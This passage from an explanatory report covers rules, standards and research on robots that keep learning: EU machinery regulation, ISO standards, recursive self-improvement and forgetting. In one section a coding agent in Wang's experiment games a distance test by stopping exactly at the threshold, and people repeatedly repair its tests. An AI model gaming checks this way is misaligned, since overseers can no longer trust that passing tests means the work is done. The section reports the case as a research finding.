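Official guidance may settle the dispute, but it isn't finished. IBF Solutions, which sells compliance software, reports in its *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* that the European Commission had published four chapters of the guidance by November 2026. The editors hadn't yet agreed on the text about AI-based safety functions.

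A machine that changes through learning may also legally count as a new one. A change after the sale is a "substantial modification" if the manufacturer didn't plan it, it creates or increases a risk, and that risk requires significant new protection. Whoever makes the change must then have the machine's compliance assessed again. Learning that the manufacturer planned for doesn't count, so manufacturers have a reason to describe in advance what the robot may learn. A customer who adds their own learning system may take on the manufacturer's duties.

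### The 2026 changes and the AI Act

The EU's AI Act would have imposed a second set of rules on some of the same machines. In 2026 the EU changed this with the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). According to KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the change for machinery came at short notice and remained contentious for a long time. The regulation was published on 24 July.

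Most of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems no longer apply directly to machinery. Under the final text from the Council of the European Union (2026), the Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as quality management, monitoring after the sale and reporting serious incidents, which are especially relevant to a robot that keeps changing. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that, in principle, manufacturers won't need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

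The amendment did not change the Regulation's own starting date. A later paper for the Assembly in Northern Ireland, where this part of EU law also applies, still gives the date as 20 January 2027.

Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, argue that the change leaves workers' legal protection uncertain for two years. In their hypothetical example, a forklift's AI fails to recognise a person, the emergency brake doesn't engage, and no record shows whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. Manufacturers can follow the AI Act's technical standards in the meantime, but standards can't create rights that the law doesn't provide.

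There is a gap, but it is smaller than "limbo" suggests. The same reform postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk AI in other products to August 2028 as well, so machinery is not formally behind them. From January 2027, self-evolving safety systems will already need an outside assessment and records of their decisions. It is less clear that these requirements cover the forklift, because its detector may have stopped learning before it left the factory. Ståhl and Romani also worry that a narrower definition of "safety component" could exclude AI-assisted braking. The final text excludes AI used only for convenience or performance, but it includes any AI whose failure would endanger health and safety.

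The machinery Regulation may eventually produce better evidence on accidents. Every five years, member states must supply data on accidents and serious "close calls" involving the riskiest categories of machinery, which include self-evolving safety systems. The data would be useful here only if they distinguished systems that were still learning from those that had stopped.

### Standards for industrial and balancing robots

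Laws set general requirements, and technical standards describe ways to meet them. The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which was revised in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot itself, which is treated as an incomplete machine because its dangers depend on its use (ISO, 2025). Part 1 excludes medical robots, consumer products and service robots that the public can approach, so it doesn't cover a robot that learns in somebody's home. Part 2 covers the finished installation, from integration through maintenance to decommissioning (ISO, 2025).

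iTeh's *Robotics — Safety requirements* lists what Part 1 contains, including limits on motion, force and power, speed and separation monitoring, and procedures to check that the robot performs safely under specified conditions. The limits work equally well whether or not the policy is learning. The checks are a different matter, because they apply to the robot as it was on the day. If the policy changes, somebody has to decide whether the specified conditions still cover what the robot does.

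In September 2026 the EU formally recognised both parts, according to IBF Solutions, so a manufacturer that follows them can presume it meets the legal requirements they cover. But this recognition was under the old directive, which expires in January 2027.

Neither part of ISO 10218 was written for robots that balance. BSI, the British standards body, notes that it doesn't address the risks of moving around and that the standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing robots, although such robots are already at work. A new standard, ISO 25785-1, which ISO lists as a committee draft, is meant to fill this gap. It will cover industrial robots that need active control to stay upright, whether they have legs or wheels. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, published by Novanta, a company in the working group, reports that the work began in July 2025 and should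 take three years. The standard would arrive around the middle of 2028, more than a year after the machinery Regulation takes effect. DIN, the German standards body, lists hazards the new standard leaves out, including extreme climates, explosive surroundings and dangerous loads such as molten metal.

These standards define their scope by where a robot works and how it keeps its balance, rather than by whether it learns. ISO 25785-1 will still have to address stopping, because the machinery Regulation requires that nothing prevent a machine from stopping and that none of its moving parts fall, and a humanoid that loses power in mid-step can't meet both requirements. A learned policy for falling could reduce the damage, but it would be a safety function based on machine learning, and if it kept learning after the sale, an outside assessor would have to evaluate it.

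## Whether learned robot skills accumulate as in evolution

For robot skills to evolve, new variants would have to arise, something would have to keep the better ones, and later learning would have to build on those. The process would also have to run without people, because otherwise it could go only as fast as they can reset objects and score attempts.

The Khepera came close to meeting all four conditions in the 1990s, when it evolved for ten days and people only had to replace the bulbs in its lamp. But it improved at only one task. The open question is whether skills build on one another, so that a robot learns its hundredth task more easily than its first.

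### Where the comparison with biology fails

An animal's genes don't record what it learns. A wolf may become an excellent hunter, but its cubs still have to learn to hunt. A robot stores what it learns as numbers in a file, so another robot can inherit them directly.

Copying also spreads a skill much faster than breeding does. Suppose 1% of a population carries a gene that gives its carriers 1% more offspring. In a simple model, the gene takes about 460 generations to reach half the population. The operator of a robot fleet can install a better policy on every robot overnight. But this reduces variety, and robots that all run the same policy share its flaws. MAP-Elites keeps thousands of different gaits partly for this reason.

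Natural selection has no target, and any trait can spread if its carriers leave more offspring. A robot's policy, by contrast, spreads if it does well on a measure that a person chose, such as the number of shirts it folds. This speeds up progress on that measure, but it doesn't reward the robot for learning skills that the measure leaves out.

Training a robot on a new task can erase an old skill, because its policy usually stores all its skills in the same set of numbers. A species, by contrast, doesn't lose the ability to walk when one of its members learns to swim.

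### Getting better, and getting better at learning

Han, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, separate what a robot can do from the process that improves it. If a robot arm keeps dropping things and retrains its policy on the failures, its grasping improves. The system might also notice that its training data contain too few slips, change how it selects data and use the new method from then on. In that case the learning process has changed as well. They write the two kinds of change as

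$$x_{t+1} = U_{\varphi_t}(x_t, D_t), \qquad \varphi_{t+1} = R(\varphi_t, x_t, D_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the learner, which includes the robot's policy and stored skills, and $D_t$ is the experience available in round $t$. The improver $\varphi_t$ is the set of procedures that select experience, score it and turn it into updates. $U$ updates the learner, and $R$ revises the improver.

In most robot learning, $\varphi$ never changes. In FIND, for example, the arm practises different tasks as it improves, but the rule for choosing them stays the same. Self-improvement becomes recursive when the system revises $\varphi$ and then uses the new version to train the learner.

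This could make a large difference over time. If each round of training removes 20% of the remaining failures, about a third of the original failures are left after five rounds. If the share removed instead rises by five percentage points each round, about a sixth are left.

Han and colleagues define four levels of evidence. The examples here continue the case of the clumsy arm:

| Level | Claim | Example |
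|---|---|---|
| L0 | The robot adapts during a task, but the change disappears at the next reset | It tightens its grip after a slip, then starts the next attempt as before |
| L1 | Experience produces a gain that lasts into later attempts | After retraining, it drops fewer objects the next day |
| L2 | The system changes its own learning process and keeps using the new version | It selects training data in a new way from then on |
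| L3 | The new process produces larger gains than the old one in a fair test | From the same starting policy, the new way of selecting data leads to fewer drops |

For L3, both processes must start from the same learner $x_0$ and have the same limits $B$ on robot time, computing and human help. If $J$ is the score in an independent test, the gain from process $\varphi$ and the advantage of a revised process $\varphi'$ are

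$$G(\varphi) = J\left(U_{\varphi}^{B}(x_0)\right) - J(x_0), \qquad \Delta G = \mathbb{E}\left[G(\varphi') - G(\varphi)\right]$$

Suppose the robot starts with a success rate of 50%. If the old process raises it to 60% and the new one raises it to 72%, the new process has an advantage of 12 percentage points. But if the old process lowers it to 40% and the new one lowers it to 45%, the new process still has an advantage of 5 points, although both made the robot worse. Han and colleagues therefore also require the new process to raise the success rate above its starting level.

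They suggest running this test in two ways. Giving both processes the same data shows which uses it better. Letting each collect its own data also measures how well it chooses what to practise.

Han and colleagues don't assign levels to individual systems, but they find several established routes to lasting gains, which correspond to L1. Their evidence includes FIND's improvement on eight tasks and the Learning While Deploying fleet's rise from 92% to 97% as it practised restocking a freezer. Another example is RoboCoach, which uses a world model to guide which skills a robot practises next. With 150 additional human demonstrations, average success on three real tasks rose from 13% to 75%, compared with 30% when the extra demonstrations were spread evenly.

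The examples cited for L2, changes to the learning process, include ENPIRE, whose agents edit the training code, and Eureka, which rewrites the reward between rounds of training. These systems revise only part of the process, since the procedure Eureka uses to write rewards can stay fixed. L3 on physical robots is still a proposal for future experiments, and the closest models for such a test so far come from research on software agents.

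### 123 rounds that didn't add up

A system can keep making changes that pass their tests without getting closer to its goal. *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (Wang, 2026) describes several weeks of such changes in a simulator. Coding agents wrote a robot's skills, tested them and installed outside models when something was missing. People were allowed to repair the tests but not to write skills. The main task was to put mustard and mayonnaise on the top shelf of a fridge, which took about 15 steps.

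The system did make one impressive discovery, that the robot had to search for the jars. They started out of view, and nobody had told the agent this. Once the failure reports correctly recorded that the target wasn't visible, the agent requested a model for choosing where to look, found a bug in the model and built a search skill. By round 16, the robot looked around when it couldn't see a jar.

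After 123 rounds, however, the robot had never completed the fridge task. Its image model could detect shelves but not identify the top one. The agent tried to solve this with geometric rules, and one skill grew to about 3,000 lines of code with 33 adjustable thresholds. The agent later installed models better suited to the problem, but the robot never used them.

This kind of standstill is likely in a long task because the robot must complete each step before it can try the next. If the first five steps each succeed half the time, the robot reaches the sixth in about 3% of its attempts. It therefore gets almost no evidence about the later steps, though it gets plenty about the early ones. If one step always fails, the whole task fails, however much the robot improves at the others.

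People also had to repair the tests about twice for every skill change the system accepted. One test counted the robot's hand as close enough if it was within a set distance of the target, and the agent learned to stop at exactly that distance.

Wang argues that a stronger coding agent would not have solved these problems. That is hard to establish from one long run without a comparison group, and ASPIRE's results give some reason to doubt it, since success there depended heavily on the language model. But a stronger agent would still have optimised whatever the faulty tests measured.

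### Gains on tasks the robot never practised

Skills can build on one another only if practising some tasks also helps the robot with others. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026) tested this entirely in simulation. The robot had to pick up household objects, and it started with a VLA that succeeded about 30% of the time on the training tasks. The experiments ranged from one object in one scene to 12 objects in 12 scenes each, or 144 tasks. The robot practised for ten rounds, attempting each task 20 times per round.

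They compared three ways of learning from the attempts:

- **Copying successes.** The policy trains on its own successful attempts.
- **Choosing with a critic.** The policy stays unchanged. It proposes 32 possible actions, and the robot uses the one that a critic rates highest.
- **Training with a critic.** The policy itself changes to produce actions that the critic rates highly.

After practising a single task, the robot got worse at picking up unfamiliar objects. With enough variety in training, the two methods that used a critic instead raised success by up to 58 percentage points on familiar objects in new scenes, and by up to 39 points when the objects were also new. Copying successful attempts helped much less.

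The gains were largest when the new objects resembled the old ones. For example, practice with a spatula helped the robot pick up a knife. With the unchanged policy and a critic, success with wine bottles reached 44% only in the largest experiment, which had added soap dispensers and other bottle-like objects. Variety in objects mattered more than variety in scenes. Practising with one object in 16 scenes hardly helped with new objects, probably because a new object may need a different grasp, while a new scene mostly changes what the robot sees.

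All of these tasks involved picking something up. In a second set of simulated tasks that differed more from one another, variety reduced the damage to unpractised skills but didn't improve them. Korniak and colleagues also measured how well the trained robot did at new tasks, not how quickly it could learn them. Their results are good evidence that a skill can spread to similar tasks, but don't show whether learning speeds up.

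### How new skills erase old ones

Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, measured forgetting on real robot arms. They trained a VLA to copy 500 human demonstrations of each of five tasks, one task after another: stacking bowls, hanging up a cup, pressing a button, folding a towel and pushing a box. They scored the robot from 0 to 100, with partial credit for unfinished attempts.

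If $a_j$ is the score on task $j$ just after the robot has learned it, and $b_j$ is the score on the same task at the end of the sequence, the average change in the four older skills is

$$\text{BWT} = \frac{(b_1-a_1)+(b_2-a_2)+(b_3-a_3)+(b_4-a_4)}{4}$$

Backward transfer is the change in a robot's score on earlier tasks after it learns new ones. The robot averaged 99 points on the first four tasks just after learning them, but 18 after learning the fifth, a backward transfer of −81. It scored 0 at hanging up the cup, which it had been able to do three tasks earlier.

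The remedy was simple. Zhu and colleagues kept 100 old demonstrations, shared equally among the earlier tasks, and drew a fifth of the training batches from them:

| Training | Average score on the five tasks |
|---|---|
| One task after another | 31.4 |
| One after another, with old demonstrations mixed in | 97.2 |
| All five at once | 82.6 |
| A separate policy for each task | 86.9 |

A store a tenth of that size also prevented forgetting on average. Mixing in old data for half the batches preserved old skills even better but made new ones harder to learn.

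Learning earlier tasks also helped the robot with later ones. It scored about 11 points higher on new tasks than separate policies that each learned one task alone. On towel folding, the separate policy scored 52, while the robot trained on the whole sequence scored 96 at the end. This is some of the best evidence that skills can build on one another on real hardware, although by then the robot's policy had also received six times as much training as each separate one.

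A sequence of ten tasks that alternated between one arm and two was harder. Learning a one-armed task suppressed the movements of the other arm. Zhu and colleagues reduced the average loss to 2.7 points by replaying the two-armed tasks twice as often as the others. But people supplied all the tasks and demonstrations, so the study shows that a robot can retain skills, not that it can add them by itself.

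Large pretrained policies seem to forget less than small ones. Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning*, found in simulation that keeping 2% of the old data limited forgetting to 10 to 20 percentage points, compared with 40 to 50 for small policies trained from scratch. With no old data, the large policies also forgot heavily. But a little retraining restored the lost skills, which means much of the underlying knowledge had survived.

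Reinforcement learning may cause less forgetting than imitation. Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Recipe Works*, trained a VLA by RL on one simulated task after another without any old data, and it lost at most one percentage point on average in each of three sets of tasks. They changed the network only through a small add-on:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

Here $W_0$ is a large table of numbers from pretraining that stays fixed, while training adjusts two narrow tables, $B$ and $A$. If $W_0$ has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, and the narrow tables are 8 numbers wide, training adjusts 16,000 numbers instead of a million. The low rate of forgetting depended on combining the add-on, the pretrained model and on-policy RL, and removing any one of them made forgetting much worse. Because on-policy RL needs so much fresh data, this method suits a simulator better than a real robot.

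### Robots that never stop learning

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, wants robots to learn from their own experience throughout their working lives. On 1 September 2026, a team led by Sutton and the Chinese touch-sensor company Tashan Technology opened a "robot kindergarten" in Beijing. The Beijing Municipal Government's *A Kindergarten for Robots to Debut in Shijingshan* (2026) describes a plan for robots to explore real objects there instead of imitating people.

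In *‘Robot kindergarten’ opens in Beijing, exploring self-learning beyond human-led training*, Zhang (2026) reports Sutton's view that self-learning requires new algorithms, as well as robots and surroundings designed for learning. Kris De Asis of the Openmind Research Institute told Zhang that many robots today learn from demonstrations, remote control or simulation, and that their behaviour is largely fixed afterwards. De Asis wants them to adapt to objects and situations not covered in their training. Learning this way is slower than imitation, but De Asis describes the choice as one of "long-term versus near-term benefits".

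Lupu and colleagues built the Open Ant with the same aim. They distinguish design time, before a robot goes into regular use, from run time, when it is at work. Some knowledge is available only at run time, such as where a particular family keeps its cups or how worn a robot's left knee has become.

According to De Asis, a small spider-like robot at the kindergarten learned to move forward in about 40 minutes without prior knowledge. Zhang gives no speed, number of runs or count of resets. Forty minutes is not remarkably fast, since the HoneyBadger learned to walk after eight minutes of movement, and De Asis calls the spider-like robot's task narrowly defined. Testing whether the robot learns its second and third skills faster than its first would be more informative.

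Sutton and colleagues also have experimental evidence that a fixed policy can be fragile. In *Physical Atari*, Javed, Modayil and colleagues (2026) built a robot that plays video games by moving an ordinary joystick, using a camera to capture the screen. It learned six games, with four or five runs of each, over about 145 hours without needing human intervention.

The researchers then took policies trained for six hours and ran them on a second robot and joystick built to the same design. The policies did worse in all six games. In Pong, the paddle moved towards the ball but kept narrowly missing it. In the two games where the researchers let the policy keep learning, its score rose again.

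This is a good argument for some learning on each robot. But each Pong policy had trained on only one machine, so it could not learn how machines differ. The phone-packing policy, which had trained on 96 robots, worked almost every time on two robots it had never used, though packing a phone depends less on split-second timing than Pong does. Varied training may provide much of the robustness that Sutton hopes to get from lifelong learning, as long as it covers the differences that matter.

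### Preparing robots in advance

Most developers try to teach a robot as much as possible before deploying it. One common approach is sim-to-real transfer, according to *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026).

The main argument for simulation is the amount of practice it allows. Korniak and colleagues' largest experiment took 28,800 attempts per run. One real arm working at FIND's pace would need 16 days without a break to make that many. After broad training in simulation, As and colleagues' four-legged robot also walked well on real ground with no further learning.

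The argument for human data is that people can already do the tasks. Beijing Municipal Government's *Over 10,000 Square Meters* (2025) describes a training centre, in the same district as the kindergarten, that uses virtual-reality and motion-capture equipment to teach humanoids jobs such as sorting materials. Physical Intelligence's robots learned most of their household challenges from less than nine hours of new data per challenge. No robot has learned to make a peanut butter sandwich that quickly by experimenting from scratch.

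Supporters of learning from experience reply that homes and workplaces vary too much. Wang Peng of the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences told Zhang that no one can collect demonstrations of every situation in a complex environment. Jun Jin of the University of Alberta stated the position bluntly in the title of a May 2026 talk, *Why General-Purpose Robots Cannot Be Pretrained*.

The dispute depends on how fully developers can foresee the differences a robot will meet at work. Simulation can easily vary friction or lighting, and demonstrations can cover many kinds of cup, but neither can include a fault that develops after two years of use. Zhang expects learning from experience to complement the other methods rather than replace them, and systems such as FIND already combine demonstrations with practice. Javed and colleagues suggest comparing simulation, human data and direct practice on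 their game-playing robot, which would be a fairer test than comparing different laboratories' best results.

### What sets the pace

A robot's practice is limited by physical things that a better algorithm can't remove. AI agents could relieve some of these limits more easily than others:

| Limit | What AI agents could do | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Real time | choose more informative attempts and rehearse in a simulator first | each real attempt takes as long as the movement |
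| Judging success | write scoring programs and check them against recordings | outcomes the sensors can't detect, and loopholes in the score |
| Resets | write reset routines and choose tasks that undo each other | broken, used-up or unreachable objects |
| Wear | find early signs of damage and make movements gentler | somebody has to replace the parts |
| Fleet size | schedule the robots and restart them after software faults | robots need money, space and maintenance |
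| Copying | test each policy on its new robot and adapt it | no two robots are exactly alike |

Agents can probably help most with judging success, because much of that work is writing programs and looking at images, which ENPIRE's agents already do. Wang's experiment shows why people still have to check the result, since faster agents will only exploit a wrong test sooner.

Wear is harder to deal with without a person. The plastic gears in Javed and colleagues' first robots wore out, a plastic connector broke, and then the joystick failed because the robot moved it too abruptly. The team fitted metal parts and made the movements smoother. They also added a "reflex" that stops a motor and releases it for a thousandth of a second when its current rises above 1.2 amperes. After that, the robot ran for weeks. An agent with access to the motor readings could have tuned the movements or written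 the reflex, but a person would still have had to fit the gears.

Speeding up the research also has diminishing returns while the robots stay the same. Suppose one round of improvement takes eight hours of practice and 16 hours of analysis and programming. If agents cut the analysis and programming to one hour, a round takes nine hours instead of 24. Even if they did that work instantly, a round would still take eight hours. To go faster, the developers would need more robots, a simulator reliable enough to replace part of the practice, or a learning method that needs fewer attempts.

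Han and colleagues point out that fewer robot trials may mean more demonstrations or more human maintenance, so they recommend reporting robot time, computing, human time, energy and resets separately. They would also count failed attempts and the resources used to discover a better learning method, which may far exceed those needed to use it.
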